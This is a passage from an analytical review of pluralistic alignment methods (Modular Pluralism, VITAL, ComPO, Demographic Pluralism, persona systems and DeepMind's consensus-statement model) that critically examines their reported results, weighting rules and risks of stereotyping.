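| Distance from national surveys (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

When the task was to judge how a value bears on an action, Modular Pluralism raised accuracy from the plain model's 60.0% to 73.0%, but this was only about 7 points better than prompting. With the ambiguous "either" cases removed, the plain model scored 84.0%, prompting 85.1% and Modular Pluralism 85.5%, so most of the gain probably came from recognising when a value could count either for or against an action. Routing did worse than the plain model, which suggests that a single badly chosen comment can mislead the general model.

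Some of the largest relative gains started from very poor scores. The chat version of Llama 2 13B had an accuracy of 21.0% on the same three-label task, below the 33% or so expected from random guessing. Modular Pluralism raised its accuracy to 52.2%, a relative improvement of almost 150%, but the model was still wrong nearly half the time.

Steering to US groups improved less, from 53.1% to 56.4% for ChatGPT. Across the two main models, ChatGPT and Llama 2 13B, the relative gain over the best baseline was largest for political parties, at 12.8% compared with 8.9% overall. The researchers had chosen the community models' training texts by political leaning, so one would expect this result if the models carry some real political information. But for race, Llama 2 13B did slightly worse with the method than with prompting.

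On MoralChoice, the chat versions of some models were overconfident. Llama 3 8B's distance from the target was 0.01 in clear scenarios but 0.39 in ambiguous ones. Modular Pluralism reduced the distance in ambiguous scenarios to 0.33 and raised it to 0.02 in clear ones. Prompting reduced it further in ambiguous scenarios, to 0.29, but raised it more in clear ones, to 0.06. The two methods' overall distances were therefore almost equal, at 0.170 and 0.176.

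A model can often move closer to survey results just by becoming less certain, whatever the communities' comments contain. The researchers checked for this by measuring entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the answers. On OpinionQA, the method raised the entropy of ChatGPT's answers from 0.40 to 0.71, so greater uncertainty may explain part of its improvement. The raw version's entropy barely changed, at 1.06 compared with 1.07, but its distance from the national surveys still fell from 0.360 to 0.274. This suggests that the comments supplied some information about what people think.

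The gains were less consistent for raw models, which are worse at following instructions. Modular Pluralism lowered the raw Gemma 7B's accuracy in steering to values from 43.3% to 39.8% and moved it further from the targets on MoralChoice.

### How many values the answers cover

The headline result for Overton pluralism is an average rise of 68.5% in the coverage of values. To measure coverage, a natural-language-inference model compares each sentence of the answer with GPT-4's explanation of each listed value. A value counts as covered if the inference model finds it most likely that at least one sentence implies the explanation. For a situation with a set $V$ of listed values, the score is

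$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\max_i\ \mathbb{1}\big[\text{sentence } s_i \text{ implies explanation } e_v\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers then averaged the scores over 3,132 situations. A score of 0.29 therefore means that the answers expressed 29% of the listed values on average. With about seven values per situation, ChatGPT went from covering roughly 1.4 of them to covering 2.

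A broader pool of communities raised coverage further. The researchers trained a second set of community models, one for each continent, on *CultureBank* (2024), a collection of about 23,000 descriptions of cultural practices from TikTok and Reddit. They tried these models in place of the six political ones and then alongside them.

| General model | Political models | Cultural models | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
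| Llama 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The paper attributes its Llama 2 results to the 13B model. But the scores for the political pool are almost certainly from the 7B model, since they match the paper's 7B results exactly on all five measures listed. This matters because, with political communities alone, adding comments lowered the 7B model's coverage from 0.17 to 0.15, while it raised the 13B model's from 0.17 to 0.29 and the 70B model's from 0.19 to 0.36. A general model apparently has to be good enough at summarising before extra comments help it.

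Even with both sets of communities, ChatGPT's answers left out 62% of the listed values. The larger pool may have done better because it combined two kinds of community, or because it gave the general model more comments to draw on. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no equally large pool of similar models for comparison.

These absolute figures depend heavily on the inference model. The figures above come from one that specialises in checking factual claims. When the researchers switched to a more general one, WANLI, ChatGPT's coverage with the political communities was 0.55 instead of 0.29, while the plain model scored 0.25. With the political communities, the answers therefore left out a little under half of the values when measured with WANLI, but most of them when measured with the original inference model. Modular Pluralism came first with both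 inference models, so its lead over the baselines is more trustworthy than any particular percentage.

People also preferred Modular Pluralism's answers. Five annotators compared 100 pairs and chose the answer that better reflected pluralistic values. In the pairs that compared Modular Pluralism with prompting, they preferred Modular Pluralism 62.9% of the time and prompting 17.1%, with ties in the rest. GPT-4 judged 600 pairs and favored Modular Pluralism by a smaller margin, 46.0% to 29.5%. The human figures rest on few comparisons because the 100 pairs were spread over three baselines. The annotators also agreed with one another only moderately.

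Modular Pluralism's lead over prompting doesn't extend to every subject. On health questions, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) found in *VITAL* that the chat versions of all eight models they tested covered more values with prompting than with Modular Pluralism.

### How much the comments shape the answer

The argument for the method depends on the general model using the comments. *Modular Pluralism* suggests that developers could fill gaps in representation with "surgical control", which would require a new community's comment to affect the answer predictably.

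The researchers also tested this with an inference model, counting a comment as reflected if it implied at least one sentence of the final answer. On average, the final answer reflected 51.2% of the comments, or about three of the six. It reflected comments from the Reddit models more often than those from the news models (57.7% versus 44.7%). The researchers found no significant bias against left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning comments.

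A comment can pass this test even if its main point is missing from the answer. Suppose a comment on putting down an injured animal argues that only vets should decide, and calls the decision difficult. The comment would count as reflected if the answer merely said that the decision is difficult. The general model might have written that sentence anyway, and the analysis did not include a comparison with answers written without comments. The share of comments that actually changed an answer could therefore be well below 51.2%. However, an inference model can also miss a point that the general model has reworded, which would lower the measured share.

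The researchers also found that, on average, 33.8% of an answer consisted of sentences that none of the comments implied. They regard this as a strength because the general model can add values that the communities missed, and because the stronger models both reflected more comments and added more material. Some of these sentences may instead combine points from two comments without following from either one alone. Still, up to about a third of the text may come from the general model, whose omissions the method is supposed to correct.

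For Overton pluralism, a developer who adds a community can influence the answer but not control it. The new comment has about an even chance of being reflected in the answer at all, and the general model selects what to keep and how much space to give it. A small community whose comment resembles no other is not guaranteed a sentence in the answer. Developers have more control when they average distributions, because they set the weights, but the result still depends on how the general model interprets each comment.

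### Adding a missing community

The six political models came from US news and mostly Western Reddit forums, and the results by country reflect this. Modular Pluralism brought the general models' answers closer to national surveys by 25.8% for the United States but by only 9.3% for Nigeria. To test whether they could narrow such gaps, the researchers added the cultural model for either Asia or Africa to the political pool and repeated the GlobalOpinionQA test.

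The Asian model reduced the distance from survey answers in Japan and India by an average of 5.2%, and the African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. The researchers report that results for unrelated countries did not get worse. This supports the method's central idea, because the improvement appeared where the added model was supposed to help. But the reductions were small, about 0.02 on distances of around 0.3.

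Equal weights would limit the effect of any added model. A seventh community gets one-seventh of the total weight:

$$d_{\text{new}}=\tfrac67\,d_{\text{old}}+\tfrac17\,d_7$$

If the general model gives an answer an average probability of 30% after the six political comments and 80% after the new one, the combined probability is only about 37%. The formula allows a developer who wants to match opinion in Nigeria to give the African model much more weight. The training text is probably another limit, because *CultureBank* consists of people's own descriptions of cultural practices, which may reveal little about how Nigerians or Kenyans answer survey questions on politics and the economy. The single model for Asia also has to represent both Japan and India.

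Adding communities can also make other results worse. When the researchers combined the political models with the full set of cultural ones, the distance between ChatGPT's answers and the national surveys fell from 0.316 to 0.300. But on the US survey questions in OpinionQA, the distance from the requested group's answers rose from 0.35 to 0.47. All six political models were still in the pool, so the general model may have selected less suitable comments when it had more to choose from. A developer who adds a community for one purpose would therefore need to retest the whole system for the others.

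### The cost of extra models

Every community model uses computing power each time it comments. The researchers estimate that this adds about 10% to the computation for a general model with 405 billion parameters, since six models of 7 billion parameters add up to 42 billion. The increase is much larger for a small general model such as Llama 2 13B, because the six community models together have more than three times as many parameters as it does.

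The estimate also leaves out some of the general model's computation. To average distributions, the general model has to answer the question six times instead of once. For steerable pluralism, the researchers estimate only 1.7% extra computation, assuming that just one community model runs. But the selection step they define compares comments from all six. Choosing a community before any of the models comments would take less computation, but the routing baseline does this, and it did much worse in the steering tests.

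One way to avoid these drawbacks is to train a single model to present several perspectives. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Their model has only 3 billion parameters, and it scored 19.1% higher in relative terms than a modular system on a test of how many perspectives an answer covers.

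## Choosing and testing the communities

A modular system can only pass on the views of the communities its developers include, and developers have defined "community" differently. *Modular Pluralism* used news outlets and Reddit forums grouped by political leaning, and then continents. Later systems use single forums, social roles, demographic groups or values.

Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating forums, roles, demographic groups and values as equivalent. People choose to join a forum and may share its habits. A role such as nurse carries responsibilities, so someone may argue one way as a nurse and vote another way as a citizen. Surveys can reach people in a demographic group, but their membership doesn't explain why any of them holds an opinion. A value such as autonomy has no members. The type of community chosen therefore affects whether anyone can check the model's output. Researchers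 can compare a model of women over 65 with survey answers, and a model of a forum with its members' votes, but they have no poll to compare with a model of "the public health perspective".

### Political communities on health questions

Shetty and colleagues tested whether the six political communities are useful outside politics. Their dataset, VITAL, has 13,601 items based on short descriptions of situations, such as refusing a vaccine, and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. They used a language model to select contested health topics from existing datasets, including Value Kaleidoscope and the two survey collections. People checked a tenth of the items and judged 80% of those to be about health.

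The table shows the percentage of listed values that each chat model's answers covered. The last column comes from a later role-based system.

| General model | Plain | Prompting | Modular Pluralism | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
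| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

In every case, adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for diverse perspectives worked better than using six trained community models. The modular method, which uses those community models, also did worse than the plain model in all but one case. It did worse than prompting at steering, too. When ChatGPT had to judge how a value relates to a situation, its accuracy was 47.0% with community models and 69.8% with prompting.

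The modular method did better at matching distributions. On moral dilemmas, it came closest to the target for four of the eight chat models, and prompting came closest for the other four. However, the plain raw version was closer still in seven of the eight cases. The even-split target for ambiguous dilemmas also favours any model whose answers are uncertain.

Longer answers account for part of the gap in coverage, because they have more sentences that could match a value. Llama 2 13B wrote about 15 sentences and covered 33% of the values with prompting, compared with about 7 sentences and 15% with the modular method. But when human annotators compared whole answers from ChatGPT, they also found no clear advantage for the modular method.

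The communities contributed little on some questions. For a situation about donating one's only kidney, none of the six comments mentioned personal autonomy or religious belief, so the general model received nothing about either. Across the dataset, the six comments together expressed 47.8% of the listed values, about twice the share in the final answers or more. The general model may therefore have dropped many of these values, although the gap may partly reflect length, since six comments contain more sentences than one answer.

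Some of the reversal may come from details of the set-up, because the VITAL situations come from the dataset on which the modular method originally beat prompting, and the measure is the same. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that community models work for politics and fail for health.

### Roles and values written on demand

Shetty and colleagues also tried replacing the models trained on community texts with an ordinary Mistral model. They wrote descriptions of 60 health-related roles, such as community health worker and patient, and had GPT-4o choose six for each situation. The Mistral model then commented in each role. The six comments covered 44.2% of the values, close to the 47.8% from the trained models, and ten roles covered 49.4%, so training on community texts added little, at least on this measure.

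*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has a model invent the roles. For each situation, DeepSeek-R1 writes six personas, each with a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. One persona, the "Public Health Steward", reasons as a utilitarian on behalf of the health system. A small Qwen model comments as each persona, and the general model uses these comments as it would those of community models.

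This system covered more values than the modular method with all seven general models tested. But the paper leaves out the prompting baseline, which did best in the earlier comparison. When that baseline is included, as in the table, prompting covers the most values with four of the seven models. The 42.7% for Qwen2.5 14B is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 25.5% for what appears to be the same configuration.

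Removing personas reduced coverage surprisingly little. With Qwen2.5 7B, coverage was 44.3% with six personas, 43.7% with three and 38.0% with one, compared with 32.4% for the plain model. Nearly half the improvement therefore came from a single persona, and that part can hardly be due to representing several communities.

*VISPA* (2026) uses values instead of personas. It scores a fixed list of values, including cultural dimensions such as individualism, for relevance to the question, then generates comments steered towards the top six. Selecting the values takes about 7 seconds per question, and writing the comments takes another 37 to 46 seconds with small Llama models.

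### Learning from a forum's votes

Forums, unlike roles, have a record of what their members approve of. For *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 Reddit forums on politics, gender and sexuality, science, finance and history. Early comments get more votes simply because more people see them. The researchers therefore counted a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other comment in the pair and received at least twice as many upvotes.

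They then trained one Llama 2 model for all the forums in each subject area, placing the forum's name before the question. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model can answer the same question differently for r/Conservative and r/askliberal.

The researchers asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes in the forum. It preferred answers from the model trained with forum names over answers from one trained without them in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the subject. Answers the model gave when supplied with a random forum's name won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with those it gave when supplied with the right name, so it had learned to use the name, most of all in politics.

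Human annotators also favoured the version with names, by 46.5% to 37.1%, in a test of eight forums. The lead was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. But only 58% of these annotators used the forum they were judging even occasionally, and the others browsed it for five or ten minutes first. Both tests partly measure whether an answer fits an outsider's idea of the forum.

In a smaller experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained reward models to predict which of two real comments had won the members' vote. Giving the models the forum's name raised accuracy from 63.3% to 64.5% for gender, from 63.4% to 64.2% for politics, and by only 0.1 points for science. This probably understates the value of the name, because both comments in each pair came from the same forum and would already suit it. Even so, the evidence from members' votes is much weaker than the win rates suggest.

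### Building groups from population statistics

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate a country's opinions without any community texts or survey answers. For each question, a language model decides which of education, religion and ethnicity matter, in addition to age and gender. The system forms every combination of the chosen attributes, such as women over 65 with a secondary education, and estimates each group's share by multiplying the national shares of its attributes:

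$$w_i\;\propto\;\prod_{k}P(A_k=a_{ik})$$

Here $a_{ik}$ is group $i$'s value for attribute $A_k$. A language model removes implausible combinations, and the system rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. For each group, Mistral 7B writes a typical persona and then several perspectives its members might hold. The general model answers the survey question from each perspective. The system averages the answers within each group, then across groups.

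The test covered 28,763 question–country pairs. With four open models, the demographic method's Jensen–Shannon distance from the real survey answers was 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for Modular Pluralism. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B on survey results did better, with a distance of 0.217 on new questions compared with 0.292 for the demographic method, but the same fine-tuning did worse than the demographic method for the other three models.

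Greater uncertainty could again explain part of the gain, so Wu and colleagues separately examined questions where more than 60% of people gave the same answer. On these questions, the method's answers were about as concentrated as those of the other methods and still had the lowest error, so it wasn't just adding uncertainty everywhere.

These systems differ most in what a developer has to do to change the communities.

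| System | Data needed | To add a community | To remove one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | A collection of texts from each community | Train another small model | Leave its model out |
| ComPO | Questions, comments and votes from each forum | Collect its votes and retrain the shared model | Retrain without its data |
| Role-based personas | None about real people | Ask for another persona | Ask for fewer |
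| Demographic Pluralism | National population statistics | Add an attribute, which multiplies the number of groups | Drop its answers and average again |

The cheapest systems to change are those with the least evidence from the people they claim to represent.

### Stereotypes in place of members' views

The main objection to all these systems is that a module may reproduce what others think of a group. A model prompted to speak as an elderly resident might complain about parking because people write about the elderly that way.

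Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give two reasons to expect this. First, online text rarely identifies its writer. A phrase like "a blind person" appears mostly in passages about blind people, which sighted people may well have written. Second, training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, so it tends to repeat a group's most common answer and leave out the variety among its members.

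They tested both with 3,200 people and 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Members of a group answered open questions as themselves, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and four models answered after being told to speak from that identity. They measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations, using six measures of similarity for a total of 24 comparisons across the four models.

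When asked what it is like to have the identity in America today, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, so most text that mentions it comes from others. Writing about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. The resemblance to outsiders varied between groups on political questions and disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

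The loss of variety was more consistent, with all four models giving less varied answers than people for almost every group and measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five possible positions across 100 answers. Models speaking as non-binary people often described having their pronouns ignored, while one human participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature didn't solve the lack of variety, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as people's.

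The models date from mid-2023. Based on the training method, Wang and colleagues predict that newer models will share both problems as long as developers train them the same way. They exclude models trained on text linked to its writers' identities. The best reply to the objection builds on this exclusion, because a community model trained on a forum's posts learns from what members wrote. The objection applies more directly to invented personas and demographic labels, where the model has only its general training to draw on.

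Real texts don't remove the second problem, however, because community models also learn to predict the likeliest text. ComPO rewards whatever most voters in a forum liked. Reddit publishes only vote totals, so Kumar and colleagues had to treat each forum as if its members agreed. They warn that such a model could create an echo chamber and marginalise members who dissent.

Another reply is to avoid identity labels. Names common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did, although a gap remained. If the aim is only to get a wide range of ideas, identity labels are unnecessary. In Wang and colleagues' tests, personas based on hobbies, personality types or star signs produced at least as much variety as those based on race or gender. Wu and Bodhwani describe value profiles, which summarise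 in words what a person's past judgements have in common. These profiles are based on evidence of that person's views, but even one that predicts their choices well may not correspond to any real community.

The demographic method addresses the loss of variety by writing several perspectives for each group. To see whether this helps within groups, Wu and colleagues compared its answers with those of matching respondents in two large international surveys. Using several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the average distance between the two sets of answers from 0.381 to 0.267. This is good evidence that the extra perspectives make the answers more realistic. But the surveys record only which option people chose, so the reasons the personas give could still be caricatures. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups barely differ, to check whether the model's answers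 show differences that don't exist.

### Overlapping and small groups

If a system has separate modules for women, pensioners and disabled people, a weighted average counts a retired, disabled woman three times. The averaging formula is valid only for groups that don't overlap and together include everyone.

The demographic method avoids double counting by giving every combination of attributes its own group, but it assumes that the attributes are independent. Suppose 20% of a city's residents are over 65 and 40% have no religion. The formula puts older people without a religion at 8% of the city. If only 15% of older residents have no religion, the real figure is 3%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and that the model used to remove implausible groups may also remove real minorities. The method doesn't include disability as an attribute, so it could not form a group of people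 who need a car because of limited mobility.

Dividing people into finer groups also leaves less data about each group. In ComPO, the gender and sexuality forums supplied about 707,000 training pairs and the history forums about 29,000. Human evaluation gave mixed results for the history forums, which the researchers think may reflect the small dataset. Their data ends in April 2023, after which they could no longer get Reddit data on the same terms, so adding a forum now would be harder. Some communities have hardly any online text. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, and mention cultures that pass on knowledge mainly by speech.

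Population statistics cover many of these people, and the demographic method improved on Modular Pluralism in poorer countries. But 17 countries had no public survey records to check its groups against. In those countries, a developer can produce a confident-looking answer for a group but cannot tell whether its members would agree.

### Who sets the weights

In all these systems, developers or their models define the communities. Kumar and colleagues picked the forums by hand, and language models chose the roles and the demographic attributes. These choices can change a result even when people's opinions stay the same.

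In the earlier example of car-free streets, giving three communities equal weights made exemptions the most popular answer, at 41.7%, ahead of broad expansion at 36.7%. Suppose the developer splits residents without cars into cyclists and bus passengers, who give identical answers. With four equal weights, broad expansion rises to 47.5% and exemptions fall to 35%. Population weights would prevent this shift, because the two new groups would share the old group's 50% weight.

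Equal weights worked slightly better than population weights in Demographic Pluralism, by up to 0.008 in distance. This seems to be because the system's estimates tended to be worse for larger groups, so population weights gave more influence to its mistakes. Wu and colleagues say this doesn't make equal weighting a general rule of fairness. A council needs weights that reflect the population if it wants to know what residents think, but it may reasonably give small groups more space when it wants to hear neglected arguments, as long as it doesn't present the result as public opinion.

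### Hateful groups

The method in *Modular Pluralism* lets any community, including a hateful one, add a model. The paper acknowledges that hateful fringe groups might seek better representation, and that someone could train a community model on hateful posts. It asks the system's operator to make sure that no community model is built for malicious purposes. The operator must then decide which groups are legitimate, and could use the same power to exclude an unpopular minority.

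Hateful views are also easier to exclude when modules are trained on separate online communities, because an operator can leave out a model trained on a hateful forum. In a system based on demographic groups, hateful opinions appear among the answers of ordinary groups, so there is no separate module to remove. Filtering the answers may be sensible when the system gives advice, but if the purpose is to estimate what a population believes, filtering makes the estimate wrong and could hide how common the hatred is.

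## Training a model to write consensus statements

In the systems above, developers decide what counts as a community, and its members usually have no say in the result. To produce a consensus statement, particular people write down their opinions, a model drafts a text for them, and they say whether they agree with it. Bakker and colleagues trained a model to write such statements in 2022 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Later systems reuse much of their design. One of these, DeepMind's Habermas Machine, adds rounds of critique and voting.

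### From a group's opinions to one statement

Groups of four or five people in the UK answered questions such as "Should we re-nationalise the railways?" Each person had five minutes to write an opinion of up to 200 words. While they waited, the system turned the opinions into a statement in three steps:

1. A version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, received the question and all the opinions and wrote 16 drafts. The order of the opinions changed from draft to draft.
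2. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft, which makes 80 predictions for a group of five.
3. A social welfare function, a rule that turns several people's approval scores into one score for the group, ranked the drafts. The group received the draft with the highest score.

Participants then rated how far they agreed with the statement, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and rated its quality on a similar scale. Before seeing any statements from the model, they also rated a blunt position statement, such as "We should re-nationalise the railways". The researchers used the position ratings to measure how divided each group was at the start.

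The researchers also used Chinchilla to generate the questions. They wrote 152 examples by hand, had the model generate 3,500 more and checked each one. They removed questions that made no sense, needed specialist knowledge or were likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory replies. Of the 2,922 that remained, they set aside 302 on separate topics to test whether the model could handle subjects absent from its training. The filtering protected participants, but it also means the results don't cover some of the most hostile disagreements.

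### Predicting agreement from a person's own words

The reward model takes the question $q$, one person's written opinion $o_i$, and a statement $s$, and returns a score $r(q,o_i,s)$ predicting how much that person would like the statement. A single model can therefore score a draft for five people by running once with each person's opinion. It can also score a draft for someone who has given no ratings, as long as they have written a paragraph stating their opinion.

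Every participant rated each statement twice, and the researchers discarded the ratings of the third or so whose two answers differed too much. They then paired statements that the same person had rated on the same question, and kept the pairs whose ratings were more than one point apart. The final model used about 10,400 pairs. The reward model learned to predict which statement in a pair the person had preferred. In the usual form of this training, the scores $r(q,o_i,s_1)$ and $r(q,o_i,s_2)$ go into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the predicted chance that the person prefers $s_1$. The trained model predicted people's preferences better than simple rules such as picking the longer statement or the one that shared more words with the opinion.

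How accurately a model can predict someone's rating is limited by what that person has written. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tested a related predictor on 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements each. They compared each person's ratings with the probability a language model gave each statement when provided with that person's opinion. The match improved as the model received more of the opinion, but remained fairly weak even with the full text. Bakker and colleagues' reward model had the advantage of being trained on real ratings, but any such system has little information about someone who writes two vague sentences. A welfare function applied afterwards doesn't account for how accurate each prediction is.

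### Two rounds of training

Because there were no consensus statements to learn from at the start, the researchers prompted the original Chinchilla with a short text about a citizens' jury that had reached a common view, and later added three examples of the task. Participants rated six of the resulting statements per question. The model had written two of these from everyone's opinions, two with one opinion missing and two with two missing, though participants didn't know this.

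The researchers trained the writing model on statements with high quality ratings and the reward model on agreement ratings. In the second round, the newly trained writing model produced 16 drafts at a time, and the reward model selected which ones people would rate. The researchers then retrained both models from the original Chinchilla on the data from both rounds. The training drew on ratings or opinions from 1,524 people, and 3,880 statements passed the quality filter. The paper's main text gives the filter's cut-off as an average rating of 6 out of 7, but its appendix gives 5 for the training texts and 6 for the texts used to check progress.

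The writing model was trained on statements filtered by quality, not agreement. This was meant to teach clear writing while keeping a range of stances among the drafts. A statement that one group liked may be useless to a group with different opinions. If the model had learned only from popular statements, it might have produced only a few safe positions, leaving the reward model few distinct drafts to rank. Filtering by quality also lets a developer change the welfare function later without retraining anything.

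The second round made the reward model only about one percentage point more accurate. Since collecting ratings was expensive, the researchers stopped there.

### Combining several people's scores

Bakker and colleagues took their welfare functions from a family used in economics. If $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$ in a group of $n$, the group's score is

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\begin{cases}\left[\dfrac1n\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1\\[2ex]\sqrt[n]{u_1u_2\cdots u_n} & \alpha=1\end{cases}$$

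The number $\alpha$ measures aversion to inequality. At $\alpha=0$ the formula is the ordinary mean, which is the utilitarian rule. At $\alpha=1$ it is the geometric mean, which is the Nash rule. As $\alpha$ grows towards infinity, the score approaches that of the least satisfied person, which is egalitarian welfare.

Suppose three residents disagree about car-free streets, and the system has two drafts. The first calls for broad expansion. Two residents would strongly agree with it (7 each), but the third, who needs a car, would disagree (2). The second proposes expansion with exemptions, and all three would somewhat agree with it (5 each).

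| Rule | Broad expansion (7, 7, 2) | With exemptions (5, 5, 5) | Selected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, α = 0 | 5.33 | 5 | Broad expansion |
| Nash, α = 1 | 4.61 | 5 | With exemptions |
| α = 2 | 3.82 | 5 | With exemptions |
| Egalitarian, α → ∞ | 2 | 5 | With exemptions |

Under the Nash rule, the score is the cube root of 98 (7 × 7 × 2), or 4.61. The result changes at an α of just under 0.5, so even a mild aversion to inequality is enough to reject the draft that one resident dislikes.

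The formula gives no reason to choose one value of α over another. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked participants to pick the best compromise among health proposals that would benefit three groups unequally, for example by shortening the wait for an appointment. When the utilitarian and Nash rules selected different proposals, participants strongly preferred the Nash choice. This is some evidence that a plain average doesn't match what people mean by a compromise, although minutes saved are easier to compare between people than degrees of agreement.

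Bakker and colleagues used a range of α values during training, but chose the utilitarian rule for their main system because its results are easier to interpret.

### How people rated the statements

The researchers compared their system with three simpler ones. Two used the original Chinchilla, one with examples in the prompt and one without. The third used the trained writing model but showed people a single draft, without using the reward model to choose among several. For each group, the researchers averaged the agreement ratings and recorded which system had the higher average, ignoring ties.

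The full system beat both prompted models more than 70% of the time and did about as well on new topics as on familiar ones. It also won when the researchers compared the ratings of each group's least satisfied member. Training mattered more than size, since a version with only 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the large model's data, beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model about 75% of the time.

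The effect of selection is clearer in the measures of division within a group. The table covers groups that had split over the position statement, which happened on about half of the questions.

| System | Rounds with a statement that won unanimous support | Statements less divisive than the position statement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples | 33.8% | 54.6% |
| Prompted, with examples | 31.6% | 53.1% |
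| Trained, single draft | 31.9% | 58.8% |
| Trained, best of 16 drafts | 40.8% | 65.6% |

Training the writing model did not increase unanimity on its own. Selecting among drafts raised it by about nine percentage points, though each of the percentages compared has a margin of error of about five points. But training the writing model had a larger effect than selection on people's agreement in general.

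Unanimous support is also a modest standard here. It requires only that everyone "somewhat agree", and because the paper's formula leaves out neutral ratings, some groups counted as unanimous may have included someone who was indifferent. The system still failed to reach unanimous support in almost 60% of the divided rounds.

In a separate test, participants rated the model's statements alongside the opinions of the other people in their group. Each person's favourite statement beat their favourite opinion 65% of the time, or 59.5% on new topics. But people had written those opinions to state a personal view, not to find common ground, so it is unsurprising that participants preferred a text written with their own opinion in mind. The comparison can't show whether the model writes better compromises than a person would, because the researchers didn't ask people to write any.

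One of their examples also shows that a compromise may not be the text people agree with most. Four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed a ban, though two of them stressed protecting children, and the fourth wanted smoking banned everywhere. The full system's statement supported a ban in public places but not at home, and received ratings of 5, 7, 3 and 7. The single-draft version proposed a ban in homes with children, which looks more like a compromise, but it received lower ratings of 4, 6, 2 and 4, including from the person who wanted a total ban.

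### What happens when the system leaves out an opinion

People might have liked the statements simply because they were sensible and well written, regardless of what the group had said. To test this, Bakker and colleagues used statements the model had written from only three or four of a group's five opinions. If the statements were generic, the people whose opinions were left out should have agreed with them as much as the others did.

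Participants agreed less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings differed by only 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. Participants could therefore recognise a well-written text that didn't represent their views, and the statements did depend on whose opinions the model was given.

The test is good evidence that contributing an opinion matters on average, but it can't show that the system weighs contributions fairly. A statement could produce the same gap by closely following one or two of the included people. Something like this happened in an example the researchers selected at random from the divisive questions. Five people discussed whether the government should subsidise house prices. One opposed the idea, and another would support it only if the budget allowed after priorities such as the health service. The model's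 statement opened with a sentence in favour of subsidies and then copied a third participant's paragraph almost word for word, including the remark "I wouldn't want this to be seen as a handout to the idle". It left out both the opponent's argument and the point about the budget.

### Why the welfare function made no difference

In the car-free example, changing the rule changes the winning draft. Bakker and colleagues tested whether it also changes how satisfied people are. Their system selected statements under the utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules, and people rated them. The egalitarian rule should have produced the highest ratings from the least satisfied group member, and the utilitarian rule the highest average ratings.

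No rule did reliably better by its own standard. In the only comparison where the difference was distinguishable from chance, the least satisfied person was happier with the utilitarian statements than with the egalitarian ones, the opposite of what was expected.

The researchers suggest that the rules mostly favour the same statements. Utilitarian selection had already raised the minimum rating as well as the average, which left less for the egalitarian rule to improve. Moore and colleagues' scenarios, each with three equal groups and three proposals, make this plausible. When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units, the utilitarian and Nash rules chose different proposals in only 162 of 19,657 cases, or 0.8%. When benefits could take any value between 1 and 101, they did so about 17% of the time. Rules have more room to differ when choosing among 16 drafts than among three proposals, but only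 if the drafts themselves differ. Language models tend to give similar answers to the same request, and if all 16 drafts took the same position, the choice of rule would make little difference.

Prediction errors are another likely cause. The mean combines everyone's predicted scores, so errors partly cancel out. The egalitarian rule uses only the lowest one, so it may reject a good draft because the reward model's prediction for one person is too low.

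Comparing one person's score with another's is also problematic. Bakker and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that such comparisons are valid, but their reward model learned only from pairs of statements rated by the same person, and the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 4 to every score for one resident would therefore leave the model's predictions for the training pairs unchanged.

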